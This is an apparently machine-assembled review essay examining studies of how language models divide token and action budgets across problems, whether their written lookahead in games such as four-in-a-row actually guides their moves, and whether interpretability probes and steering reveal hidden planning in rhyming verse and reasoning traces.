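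The oracle also benefits from luck, because the same five runs per level both guide its choice and determine its score. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem at each of three levels that fit the budget. The highest of the three observed success rates will average 68% by chance. Over six such problems, the oracle's score would average 4.1, although no allocation could average more than 3 successes. The average tool-free gap in R³-Bench was 1.16 answers, about the same as the 1.1 that luck alone produces here. The example is extreme, since luck adds nothing on problems that a model always or never solves. The oracle is also at a disadvantage because the full level it picks counts against the budget even if the run ended early. Still, the gap can't be used to measure how badly the models allocated.

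A second comparison estimates how well the models would have done by splitting the budget equally. Under moderate, tool-free pressure, the equal split beat the contest score for three of the six models according to the paper's abstract, and for four according to its results section. The comparison favors the equal split, because the appendix explains that a problem counted as solved if any of its 25 separate runs had succeeded within a sixth of the budget. If each run had only a 10% chance of doing so, the problem would still count as solved 93% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁵). The contest score was an average over ordinary runs. Fan and colleagues' equal split is much better evidence because the models actually carried it out.

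The budgets also limit what R³-Bench can show. At the 20% level, GPT-5.5 had 36 tokens for six abstract-reasoning problems, and Claude Opus 4.8 had one action for six mathematics problems. In the agentic setting, the budget covered only actions, so models could reason in text without using any of it. Wang and colleagues also switched off thinking in GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 because they could not see those models' reasoning traces. The results don't show how either model would divide a budget with thinking on.

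### Position and long context

In the tool-free contests, every model was less accurate on the sixth problem than on the first, at both budgets. The models could be dividing their budgets badly, but long prompts might also make later problems harder to solve. To check, Wang and colleagues showed DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.7-Max all six problems but asked them to solve only one, with a generous budget. Accuracy was an average of 1.1 percentage points lower than when the models saw the problem alone. The largest drop was 8.3 points, for Qwen3.7-Max on programming with tools.

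The extra problem statements therefore explain little of the gap. But this control leaves out the model's own work on the first five problems, which comes before the sixth in a real contest. Running out of tokens is probably the main cause of the decline, because answers to later problems were cut off more often in every case.

### Simple rules for spending actions

The most convincing evidence of bad allocation in R³-Bench comes from rules that the software enforced while the models worked. Under the first rule, a model had to spend one action on every problem before it could spend a second on any of them. The second rule added a limit on rechecking an answer that had not changed. Neither used hindsight. Wang and colleagues tried both with three models at the 20% agentic budget:

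| Model and subject | Own allocation | First rule | Second rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, mathematics | 4.48 | 4.56 | 4.90 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, programming | 2.60 | 4.10 | 3.86 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, abstract reasoning | 4.36 | 4.32 | 4.72 |
| GLM-5.2, mathematics | 4.48 | 4.04 | 4.20 |
| GLM-5.2, programming | 2.02 | 2.92 | 2.66 |
| GLM-5.2, abstract reasoning | 3.78 | 4.10 | 4.44 |
| Hy-3, mathematics | 1.80 | 1.64 | 1.58 |
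| Hy-3, programming | 1.00 | 1.56 | 1.36 |
| Hy-3, abstract reasoning | 1.22 | 0.48 | 0.70 |

The second rule beat the model's own allocation in six of the nine rows, and neither rule did in the other three. The gains were most consistent in programming. In one programming contest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro spent six of its seven actions on the first two problems and none on the next three, and it solved two problems. Under the second rule, it spent at least one action on every problem and solved four.

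Wang and colleagues suggest that the rules helped with programming because compilers and tests give useful feedback. The size of the budgets may be just as important. The models had seven or eight actions in programming, enough to try every problem, but only two or three in the other subjects, where the rule could do little more than stop a model from using two actions on the same problem. In programming, where the models had enough actions to allocate, a rule that ignored the model's judgement did better than the model. A system that had good control should at least match such a rule.

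It is unclear whether more capable models allocate better. Wang and colleagues conclude that general capability doesn't predict the gap to the oracle, but they had capability scores for only five models. In the agentic programming contests, more capable models had smaller relative gaps, with rank correlations of −0.80 and −0.90. These correlations aren't statistically significant with so few models, but they don't support the conclusion that capability is irrelevant.

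### Planning before any work begins

A model might know which questions deserve effort and then lose track of its plan while working. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta (2026), in *TRIAGE*, tested the plan by itself. They gave 20 models, among them Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and Kimi K2.5, sets of about 30 problems in mathematics, science, programming and other subjects. All have since been overtaken. Each model had to list the problems it would attempt, in order, with a token allocation for each. The main budget was half of what the model had used to attempt the whole set, and the researchers scored the plans against those recorded attempts:

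efficiency = (plan's score − random order's score) / (best possible score − random order's score)

A plan scores 0 if it is no better than a random order and 1 if it makes the best use of the recorded results. When the allocations were treated as advice, and each problem drew its originally recorded usage from the budget, the plans averaged 0.10, only slightly better than chance. When the allocations were binding, and a problem counted only if its allocation covered its recorded usage, the average fell to −0.60.

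The negative figure exaggerates the failure because it is measured against a random order that had no binding allocations. Still, the allocations were poor. In an analysis of single plans, 80% of the chosen problems received less than their recorded usage, typically by a factor of four. Splitting the budget equally among the same problems, in the same order, recovered 57% of the loss caused by making the allocations binding.

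A solver might write a shorter solution when given a small allocation. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta tested this by asking Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 to solve the problems within the allocations they had stated. Accuracy rose slightly, but the models kept to their allocations only 37%, 6% and 16% of the time, so their plans neither predicted nor limited how much they wrote.

As with self-rated confidence, the models seem to have more information about their prospects than their allocations reflect. For pairs of problems that they had already solved, their plans put the one that needed less of the budget first 61.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a random order. When the sets included unanswerable questions, ten models left out an average of 26% of these with extended reasoning off and 47% with it on. All ten also became better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones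 with extended reasoning on.

### Training a model to allocate

Developers can also train this skill directly. In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a very small and outdated model, on tests of three math problems that it had to answer in a fixed order. Before each problem, the model either predicted the length of its solution (under 256 tokens, 256 to 512, or over 512) or skipped the problem. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on examples with accurate predictions and sensible skips. They then used reinforcement learning, giving the model a point for each correct answer whose length it had predicted correctly. Skipping scored nothing, so it helped only by leaving tokens for later problems.

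When harder problems came first, training raised the average number of correct answers from 0.49 to 1.12 with a budget of 1,024 tokens, the same as in training, and from 0.15 to 0.93 with 512. Not all of this gain came from better allocation. With 4,096 tokens, when the budget hardly mattered, the trained model still averaged 1.13 correct answers and the original 0.64, so training must also have made the model better at solving problems or presenting answers. The effect of allocation is clearer in how much each model's average fell with a smaller budget. Cutting the budget from 4,096 tokens to 512 lowered the original model's average by 0.49 and the trained model's by 0.20.

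Some of that resilience may come from shorter solutions rather than better choices between problems. A version trained in two similar stages, but without predicting how many tokens each problem would take, scored 1.19 on the hard-first papers with 1,024 tokens, slightly more than the full method, but only 0.68 with 512. Predicting token use therefore seems to help mainly when the budget is tighter than in training.

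The model could also be using a keyword rule to decide which problems to skip. Every three-problem test paper contained one grade-school problem, one of medium difficulty and one from AIME, so the model may have learned to recognise AIME problems and skip them. To rule this out, Zhao and colleagues would need to test the model on AIME problems that it can solve with few tokens and easy-looking ones that it can't, and check which it skips.

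## Written lookahead and whether it guides the choice

A model can also use part of its budget to look ahead, writing out what might follow from each option before it picks one. Games are a good way to test whether this helps. The rules determine where each move leads, so researchers can check the model's predictions, and the opponent's replies make it risky to judge a move by its immediate effect alone.

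A player has strategic foresight if:

1. it represents the consequences of its options, including how other players will reply;
2. its predictions are accurate enough to help; and
3. its choice depends on them, so that different predictions would have led to a different move.

SR²AM's longer plans were weak evidence of foresight because a model can write out a plan that has no effect on what it does next. In the same way, a chess player could recite long, correct variations and then play the move that looked best at first sight. A spectator who heard the variations and saw a good move would probably credit the variations, and someone reading a model's trace can make the same mistake.

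Good moves don't prove foresight either. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach tic-tac-toe to three very small language models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The trained models found a best move 27% to 76% of the time, compared with 0.4% to 8.0% for untrained models using the same answer format. A player who reads ahead should treat a board and its mirror image alike, because corresponding moves have corresponding consequences. The trained models chose corresponding moves on only about 57% of such boards. Ties between equally good moves may explain some of this, but the result suggests that the models had learned to rely more on how a board looks on the page than on working out what would happen next.

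### A small game tree

Suppose a player must choose between moves A and B, and the opponent has two possible replies to each. The numbers show how good each position is for the player.

| Move | Value at first glance | After one reply | After the other reply | Value after the opponent's best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

A short-sighted player compares 5 with 3 and picks A. A player who reads the whole tree expects the opponent to choose the most damaging reply, which leaves 1 after A and 2 after B, so this player picks B. This method is called minimax. In a deeper tree, the player works backwards from the final positions, taking the highest value on their own turns and the lowest on the opponent's.

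A player can also fall between these extremes by giving the deeper value a weight g and the first impression a weight 1 − g:

value of A = (1 − g) × 5 + g × 1 = 5 − 4g

value of B = (1 − g) × 3 + g × 2 = 3 − g

The two are equal when g is 2/3. The player picks A when g is lower and B when it is higher. Researchers can estimate how much weight a player gives to looking ahead by observing its choices in many positions.

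### A tournament of 27 models

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to four-in-a-row in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*. Two players take turns placing a piece on any empty square of a four-by-nine grid, and the first to get four in a line wins. The rules are simple, but the game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions, according to *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*. It is also probably much rarer online than chess, so a model can rely less on memory.

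Each of 27 models played every other model four times, for 1,404 games in total. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took part, but their developers release only summaries of their reasoning. Chen and colleagues therefore analysed 9,696 traces from 14 other entrants, which included DeepSeek, Qwen3, Kimi and GLM models. GPT-OSS-120B entered twice, at medium and high effort. Stronger models have since appeared.

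GPT-5 converted each trace into a tree, with the candidate moves at the top, the opponent's possible replies below them, and so on. A human annotator did the same for 140 traces, and the two sets of trees were 96% similar on average. GPT-5 was less reliable deeper in the tree, but it wrongly added deep moves about as often as it missed real ones, so these errors didn't make the traces look systematically shallower than they were.

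Game researchers measure depth in plies, where a ply is one move by one player. For each entrant, Chen and colleagues averaged the depth of the longest line in each trace. These averages ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 plies, with a mean of 1.78, so a typical trace did not get past the opponent's first reply. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023), van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues inferred a depth of 4 to 6 plies for people playing the same game.

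The 140 human-made trees show little lookahead. They contain 800 candidate moves, 186 replies by the opponent and 164 moves beyond that. At least 77% of the candidates therefore had no written reply, which means the models usually did not write down the consequences that foresight would require them to predict.

Entrants that wrote larger trees won more games. In a regression on the number of candidate moves and the depth of the tree, the number of moves predicted the win rate (p = 0.0025), but depth did not (p = 0.82). This doesn't rule out some benefit from depth, because there were only 14 entrants and deeper trees also tended to include more candidate moves.

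GPT-OSS-120B provides a cleaner comparison because the same network played at two effort levels. At high effort it wrote larger trees and won more often. More reasoning therefore helped, but high effort lengthens every part of a trace, including the parts where the model only reads the board or scans it for threats. Sceptics would expect the added computation to raise the win rate whether or not the model used its lookahead.

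### Which rule predicts the moves

To find out what the moves depended on, Chen and colleagues scored positions with a formula that counts features such as central pieces and unblocked rows of two or three. They compared several rules for choosing a move from these scores. The short-sighted rule uses only the score of the board right after each candidate move. The full-tree rule applies minimax to the whole tree the model wrote. A third rule mixes the two with an adjustable weight, like g in the example.

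Each rule gives every candidate move a probability proportional to e raised to the power of the move's value. In the small tree, the short-sighted rule gives A a probability of e⁵ / (e⁵ + e³), or 88%, while the full-tree rule gives it e / (e + e²), or 27%. The rule that gives higher probabilities to the moves players make over many turns is the better fit.

For all 13 entrants with enough data, the short-sighted rule fitted better than the full-tree rule. When only one of the two predicted the actual move, it was the short-sighted rule 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. In van Opheusden and colleagues' data on people, the rule based on tree search did better.

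The scoring formula came from research on human players and might have favoured one rule, so Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with 15 more general features. The best-fitting weight on deeper values was zero for 10 of the 13 entrants. For the others it was 0.21 (GPT-OSS-120B at high effort), 0.23 (DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking on) and 0.44 (GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort). All 13 weights are below 2/3, so every entrant would favour A in the small tree.

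Despite its name, the short-sighted rule can detect an immediate threat without simulating the move that would complete the row, because its formula counts the opponent's unblocked rows of three. In four-in-a-row, a player can see much of what they need to know about the next reply from the current board.

The sparse trees also put the full-tree rule at a disadvantage. Suppose a model writes down the opponent's best reply to A but no reply to B. The rule then compares A's value after a reply (1) with B's value before a reply (3). It predicts B partly because the model hasn't considered replies that might lower B's value. If models examine their favourite moves most closely, as seems likely, the rule will often predict a different move. The formula can adjust for whose turn it is, but probably not enough to remove the problem. The results are therefore good evidence that the models didn't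 apply minimax to the trees they wrote, but weaker evidence that the deeper lines had no influence.

### Deleting the lookahead

Chen and colleagues also tested the influence of the written lines directly by deleting parts of the trace. They had Claude Opus 4.7 label each paragraph in traces by Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking with the candidate move it covered and the depth of the moves it included. They then deleted selected paragraphs, closed the trace, and made the model choose a move immediately.

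| What the trace lacked | Moves that changed |
|---|---|
| The final decision | 2.1% |
| The final decision and the longest discussion of a rejected move | 1.2% |
| The final decision and all discussion of the chosen move | 32.0% |
| The same, but with the shallow paragraphs put back | 4.1% |
| The same, but with deeper paragraphs put back as well | 3.7% |

When Chen and colleagues deleted the discussion of the chosen move from the trace, the choice changed in almost a third of cases, so the trace does affect the choice. Nearly all of the effect disappeared when they restored the shallow paragraphs. They conclude that the deeper text has a negligible causal effect on the choice.

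However, the model chose the same move 68% of the time even when the trace no longer contained any discussion of that move. The board was still in its input, so it may have worked out the move again in its internal layers. It could also have recomputed the content of a deleted deep line without writing it out. The experiment therefore shows that the model rarely needed the deep text once the rest of the trace was in place, but the text may still have had some influence when the model first wrote it.

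The shallow paragraphs may also contain conclusions that the model drew from deeper ones. A discussion often ends with a verdict such as "this square looks strong", which counts as shallow under the paper's labelling rules if it names only the candidate move. If the model reached that verdict by reading four plies ahead, the deep line would have determined the choice, but deleting that line afterwards would change nothing because the verdict would remain.

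A stronger test would be to replace one of the model's predictions with a false one. Researchers could edit a deep line so that the opponent wins, delete the text after it, and let the model continue. If the model uses its lookahead, it should abandon the move that leads to that line.

### Is the comparison with people fair?

Van Opheusden and colleagues inferred people's search depth from their moves, whereas Chen and colleagues counted the moves that language models wrote down. The human figure therefore includes unspoken thought, while the models' figure leaves out any planning in their internal states. Comparing the fitted rules is fairer because they predict moves in both cases, although the search trees are still inferred for people and taken from written text for models.

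The choice of people also matters. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, studied more than 1,000 people and 121 board games, nearly all new to the participants. They built a model of a novice who looks only one step ahead and tries out a few imagined games. It explained 81% of the variation in people's judgements of which player a game would favour. A version with an expert's scoring formula and a search about five plies deep explained 65%. The novice model also generally captured people's moves the first time they played a game.

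By that standard, a search depth of 1.78 plies is not unusual for a beginner. People look further ahead as they gain experience, but the language models in the tournament saw only the rules and the current board on each turn, so they couldn't learn from earlier games. It seems odder that some wrote out deep lines of play and then apparently gave them little or no weight when choosing a move.

### When to distrust a prediction

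Ignoring deep predictions can be rational if they are often wrong. In the small tree, let g be the probability that the deeper values are right, and suppose the first impressions are right otherwise. The formulas then give the expected value of each move, and the player should choose B only if g is above 67%. If the deeper values depend on a chain of three predictions, each 90% likely to be right, the whole chain is right 73% of the time and B is the better choice. With four predictions, the chain is right 66% of the time, so the player should choose A.

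Chen and colleagues suggest that the models may be short-sighted because their deeper predictions are too inaccurate to help. If so, the models' choices would be justified but would not be evidence of foresight, and the deep lines would waste tokens. Researchers could check this explanation by scoring the predicted positions at each depth, which is easy in a game with fixed rules.

Another approach is to give the model perfect predictions. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* tests nine models that process images and text, letting them try actions in an exact copy of their environment before acting for real. The four tasks included Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and crossing a frozen lake without falling in. If inaccurate predictions were the only obstacle, access to the copy should have helped.

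Having the option of using a simulator mostly didn't help the nine models tested, all of which are now outdated. Average success rose from 41% to 43% for GPT-5-mini and from 47% to 48% for GPT-5, stayed the same for one model and fell for the other six. Llama-4-Maverick, which used the simulator in almost every case, fell from 35% to 27%. The published usage rates imply about 680 cases per model, so the standard error of each change is roughly 2.5 points. The two gains could easily be chance, but Maverick's loss probably isn't. When every model had to simulate before acting, average success fell on all four tasks.

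Part of the loss may occur because looking ahead uses up turns. In the paper's procedure, each simulated action takes one of a limited number of turns, so an agent that simulates every action once before taking it would have only half its turns left for real actions. Even so, an agent with good foresight would simulate only when the result was likely to matter, and most of these agents would have done better without the simulator.

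### Foresight in the training update

Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to train models to anticipate other players. They used self-play, in which two copies of a model play each other and learn from the results. In PPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning, each player's update ignores how the opponent will learn in response. Their method, Foresight Policy Optimization (FoPO), adds a correction to the update:

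correction = η × (how much my result depends on your strategy) × (how my strategy affects what you learn)

Here η sets the strength of the correction. One of the training games was a version of Taboo, in which an attacker tries to get a defender to say a secret word and the defender tries to guess the word first. If blunt hints work now but teach defenders to be suspicious, PPO would reinforce them, whereas the correction would push the attacker towards subtler hints.

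This is foresight about how an opponent will learn, which is different from predicting the opponent's next reply. It is also part of the training algorithm, so the trained model may play well against others without predicting anything when it chooses a move.

Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B, both far behind current models, on Taboo and on a cooperative game in which a speaker helps a listener identify an object. They then tested the models on seven other games from γ-Bench, a set of multi-player games. Models trained with FoPO scored 1.3 to 3.4 points higher than those trained with PPO, depending on the model and the training games.

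For Qwen3-14B trained on both games, the seven scores printed for the original model average 57.7, although the paper's table lists an average of 51.5. Fine-tuning on example dialogues raised the average to 61.0. Adding PPO raised it to 62.1, and adding FoPO instead raised it to 64.3. More than half of FoPO's 2.2-point lead over PPO comes from a single game, and the main results have no confidence intervals. Still, FoPO beat PPO on average for both models and all three choices of training games, so the correction probably helped.

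The main results don't compare the length of the models' answers, so they aren't a comparison at equal compute at test time. They also don't test whether the trained models predict other players' moves more accurately or choose differently because of such predictions. They show that a model can learn to play better against others, but it could do so by learning good habits, without predicting their moves.

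### Predictions from outside the model

*SAGE* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds strategic information to the prompt without changing the model. DeepSeek v4 flash, with its thinking mode off, played three games with hidden information: Leduc Hold'em, a very small form of poker; Liar's Dice, a bluffing game; and Goofspiel, in which players bid cards for prizes. The model received move probabilities from a solver, whose strategy opponents can hardly exploit, and an estimate of the opponent's style, which other software made from earlier games. It also received short hypotheses, based on similar past situations, about what it may have overlooked.

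The table shows average payoffs against six types of opponent, with the number of tokens per game in brackets. Hypothetical Minds is a rival system that uses many more tokens on past games.

| Player | Leduc Hold'em | Liar's Dice | Goofspiel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.778 (1,823) | 0.217 (3,265) | 1.444 (2,904) |
| Model with the solver's advice | 0.953 (2,731) | 0.394 (6,251) | 1.411 (4,063) |
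| Model with the opponent estimate | 0.928 (3,863) | 0.200 (9,201) | 2.050 (4,951) |
| Solver alone | 0.914 | 0.367 | 1.081 |
| SAGE | 1.139 (4,568) | 0.494 (10,837) | 2.744 (15,868) |
| Hypothetical Minds | 0.817 (81,671) | 0.472 (543,649) | 2.836 (645,656) |

SAGE used 2.5 to 5.5 times as many tokens as the model alone, and the comparison doesn't include a version of the model that spent those extra tokens on ordinary reasoning. Added computation could therefore explain some of SAGE's advantage over the model alone. The five more elaborate language-model systems in the study used at least 2.7 times as many tokens as SAGE, but only Hypothetical Minds, in Goofspiel, achieved a higher payoff, so added computation can't explain SAGE's results against them.

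Chen, Wang and colleagues also lowered the quality of the solver's advice. SAGE's payoff in Leduc Hold'em fell from 1.139 to 0.825 when the reference was a much weaker strategy, close to the 0.778 of the model alone. This is a better test than deleting the advice, because the prompt should stay about the same length. The drop suggests that the model's choices depended on the content of the advice.

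The poker results are noisy, however. Each average covers 360 games, and a player can win 15 chips in a single game. If a typical result is 5 chips from the average, the standard error of each average payoff is about 0.26, so the fall of 0.314 could be chance. In direct play, SAGE lost an average of 2.97 chips per game to the model that had only the solver's advice. The evidence from Liar's Dice is firmer because every game is worth one point. SAGE's lead over the model alone in that game is about four standard errors, but its lead over the solver alone is slightly less than two.

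Goofspiel comes closest to meeting all the conditions for foresight. The software identified all six styles of opponent correctly within ten rounds, so its predictions were accurate. Removing the opponent estimate lowered SAGE's payoff by 0.97, more than removing either of the other components, so the choices probably depended on it. But removing it also shortened the prompt, and the prediction came from software that had tallied earlier bids, while the model worked out a good response. In one game, the software had classified the opponent as always bidding the value of the prize. When a prize worth 1 came up, the model used this to predict a bid of 1, bid 2 and won.

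## Planning in the model's internal states

A model could also look ahead without writing anything down, as Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking may have done when it played four-in-a-row. Researchers have searched for this hidden planning mostly in rhyming verse, because the end of one line limits the last word of the next before the model starts writing that line.

### Readable information and planning

The easiest way to look for planning is to train a probe to predict a later token from the model's current internal state. But a successful probe doesn't show that the model is planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, although the model only has to add two at each step. A probe can also pick up information that has no influence on the output. To test whether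 the model uses that information, researchers have to change the internal state and see whether the output changes accordingly.

Hanna and Ameisen look for two effects of such a change. In forward planning, an early representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the words in between, so that they lead up to the later word.

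After "The capital of Texas", for example, a model may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. This would be only forward planning, because the next word is "is" whichever city follows. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an" only if it is going to write "accountant". Choosing "an" for that reason would be backward planning, which is closer to foresight because the word planned for later affects the word written now.

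### Rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports the best-known case of internal planning. The researchers gave the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model far less capable than Anthropic's current ones, and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected the model to improvise until the last word and then pick one that rhymed.

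The researchers trained a second network to break the model's internal activity into features, patterns that each tend to respond to one concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line about "a powerful habit" instead. When they injected "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. The change also affected the wording before the last word, so this is evidence of backward planning too.

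The evidence comes from few examples. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports that injecting a word made the line end in that word in 70% of a sample of 25 poems, but that the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only part of the model's computation. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment because the model is not public.

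### Tests on open models

Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, all of which newer models have since surpassed. On sentences like the one about the accountant, all five models usually chose correctly when the right article was "a". When it was "an", only the largest model was reliably correct, and the two smallest always chose "a".

In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active before the article appeared. Switching off such features made "an" less likely. In sentences where a model had wrongly chosen "a", making the features five times as strong made "an" much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

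A simpler explanation is that the "accountant" feature promotes "an" directly, through a learned association. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by repeating the interventions with all other features held constant. The effects were much weaker, so the influence ran largely through other features, including some that promote "a" or "an". This is good evidence of backward planning, but only one word ahead.

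Hanna and Ameisen found less planning in couplets. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time. When they steered the larger models by changing the rhyme sound represented at the end of the first line, the models produced the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases, which shows forward planning. They then took second lines written with and without this steering, removed the last word of each, and had the steered model supply it. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often for both, so the words written under steering did not prepare for the new rhyme any better than the original words did.

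The internal mechanism they traced fits this result. The model retrieves the rhyme sound from the end of the first line only when it is near the end of the second.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, none of them current. They compared the information a probe could read from the models' internal states with the information the models used. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read the coming rhyme much better at the line break than at the first word of the next line. They then used activation patching, which copies the internal state at one position from a run on one prompt into a run on another. For example, the first line ended in "fright" in one prompt and "fear" in the other. If the model ends the "fright" couplet with "appear" after the state from the "fear" run is copied in, that state must have carried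 the rhyme.

The table shows how often the second line took on the other prompt's rhyme when Ma and Rui copied the states at every layer.

| Model | Copied at the last word of the first line | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the probe could read the rhyme at the line break, but changing the state there had almost no effect. In Gemma-3-27B, control of the rhyme moved from the last word to the line break around layer 30 of 62. Five attention heads, components that carry information between positions, caused most of this shift. Copying only their output at the line break changed the rhyme in 57% of lines, compared with 63% for copying the whole state at the best single layer. These figures come from only five pairs of prompts, and the whole-state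 rate varied from 40% to 90% between pairs.

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) drew the much broader conclusion that models with as few as 1 billion parameters plan implicitly. They tested 23 open models of up to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, which newer models have surpassed. They steered each model from one rhyme towards another by adding the average difference between its internal states for the two rhymes at a single token. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed.

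To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second line, leaving text such as "And stood for years, enduring every". The model had to finish the line with no indication that it came from a poem. All the models restored the intended rhyme ("trick", in this case) more often than chance. Steering a model's answer from "eye" towards "heart" also made it write "an" less often and "a" more often.

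Jacopin found no such planning in four older open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In one experiment, Gemma 2 2B wrote the last line of a poem while Jacopin injected the word "around" at the preceding line break. The model began the line with "around" in 703 of 720 cases, but the rhyme at the end did not change to match.

Jacopin also replaced the model's whole state at the line break with the state from a nearly identical poem that had a different rhyme. The model adopted the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. The experiment was large enough to detect a rate of 1.4%. Jacopin describes the line-break plan as "not recovered" at this scale, which leaves open whether larger models have one.

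In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B. The model continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but features for "habit" influenced the output only at the last word. When it wrote code, however, the same model sometimes seemed to plan. One task was to sort pairs by their second element, which Python selects with the number 1. A feature associated with that "1" was already active when the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead and never wrote the "1".

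The experiment doesn't show that the model wrote the comma because it was going to write the "1". Once the model closes the bracket, there is no next item for the sorting rule to determine, so the "1" would disappear whatever had made the model close it. Hanna and Ameisen's test, which held the other features constant, addresses this kind of problem, at least for articles.

### Why the conclusions differ

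Much of the disagreement comes from researchers intervening at different points in the text. Steering the last word of the first line changes what the second line has to rhyme with, so even a model that doesn't use the rhyme until the end of the second line would write the new one. An effect at that word shows only that the model uses it to rhyme, as any rhyming model must. A line break has no sound of its own, so an effect there shows that the model has stored the rhyme outside that word for later use.

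The results agree on this narrower point. Maar and colleagues found that steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma-3-27B. Ma and Rui found a pronounced effect only in Gemma-3-27B, but they didn't test Gemma 2.

Storing a rhyme sound also falls short of planning a word, because a line that must rhyme with "night" could end in "light" or "sight". Claude 3.5 Haiku represented particular words, and the rest of the line changed to suit them. Ma and Rui's patching of Gemma-3-27B shows that the model uses a stored rhyme, but it doesn't test whether the earlier words in the line lead up to that rhyme.

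The two tests of backward planning in couplets also differ in sensitivity. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering while the model supplied the last word, so the model could find a rhyme even after a badly prepared line. Small amounts of preparation would be hard to detect this way. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, which makes preparation easier to detect but allows another explanation. After a first line about the night, the second may lead to "light" because of its subject. Steering could have the same problem, because lines with different endings may also differ in topic on average. Maar and colleagues' above-chance results are therefore consistent with backward planning but don't establish it.

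Model size explains only part of the pattern. Planning for articles improved with scale in Qwen3, and the models Jacopin tested were very small. But Llama-3.1-70B showed almost no effect at the line break, while Gemma 2 9B showed a strong one. Ma and Rui don't know whether architecture or training accounts for the difference.

The choice of features matters too. Anthropic's researchers found theirs by tracing a finished line back to its causes. Jacopin couldn't do this with the available tools and instead chose features by the words they promote, which favours features that make the model write a word immediately. That search could miss a hidden plan. Replacing the whole state would be less likely to miss one, but Jacopin could run that test on only one model.

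The studies suggest that language models commonly keep track of a rhyme, but that few of the open models tested store it at the line break. There is good evidence that models choose their words to reach a planned word in the case of Claude 3.5 Haiku and in short phrases such as "an accountant", but only weak evidence that open models do this over whole lines of verse. Current models are much larger and better trained, so they may plan further ahead.

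### When a result becomes readable

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, looked for planning in reasoning traces. Their probing method, Tele-Lens, trains a small adapter for each layer of a model. The adapter transforms the layer's internal state at one token, and the model's own output layer converts the result into a prediction over the vocabulary. Xu and colleagues trained adapters to predict the final answer and the next eight tokens. To predict the total length of the trace, they replaced the output layer with one that returns a number.

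They used 12 tasks, ranging from common-sense questions to competition mathematics and artificial puzzles. The two models were Qwen3-32B and a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that they had trained on these tasks by reinforcement learning to keep its reasoning short and decisive. Both are far behind current models.

In the parity task, a model counts how often a certain digit occurs in a sequence and says whether the total is even or odd. For almost the whole trace, the probe could not predict the answer. After the models had counted the second-to-last digit, its accuracy was still 51% for both models, about the same as guessing. After the last digit, it was 94% for Qwen3-32B and 97% for the smaller model.

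On tasks that depend more on knowledge, the probe could often predict the answer within the first few tokens, but these early predictions were less accurate than the model's answers when it had to respond without a reasoning trace. Xu and colleagues conclude that these signals reflect a first impression of the answer rather than a solution worked out in advance.

The probe couldn't predict tokens far along the trace either. For the smaller model, its top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time for each of the next two tokens, but accuracy fell for tokens further ahead. The decline came later on tasks with repetitive traces.

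The probe could predict trace length on the parity task, but only because a longer sequence takes longer to count and the sequence is part of the model's input. Another task was to determine whether two points belong to the same loop of connections. Trace length there depended on the route between the points, and the probe predicted it badly.

Xu and colleagues call this a "myopic" planning horizon. One objection is that a model can't know the result of a computation before doing it. The models were near chance on parity without a trace, so there was probably no answer to detect at the start. That part of the result mostly confirms that the models need their traces.

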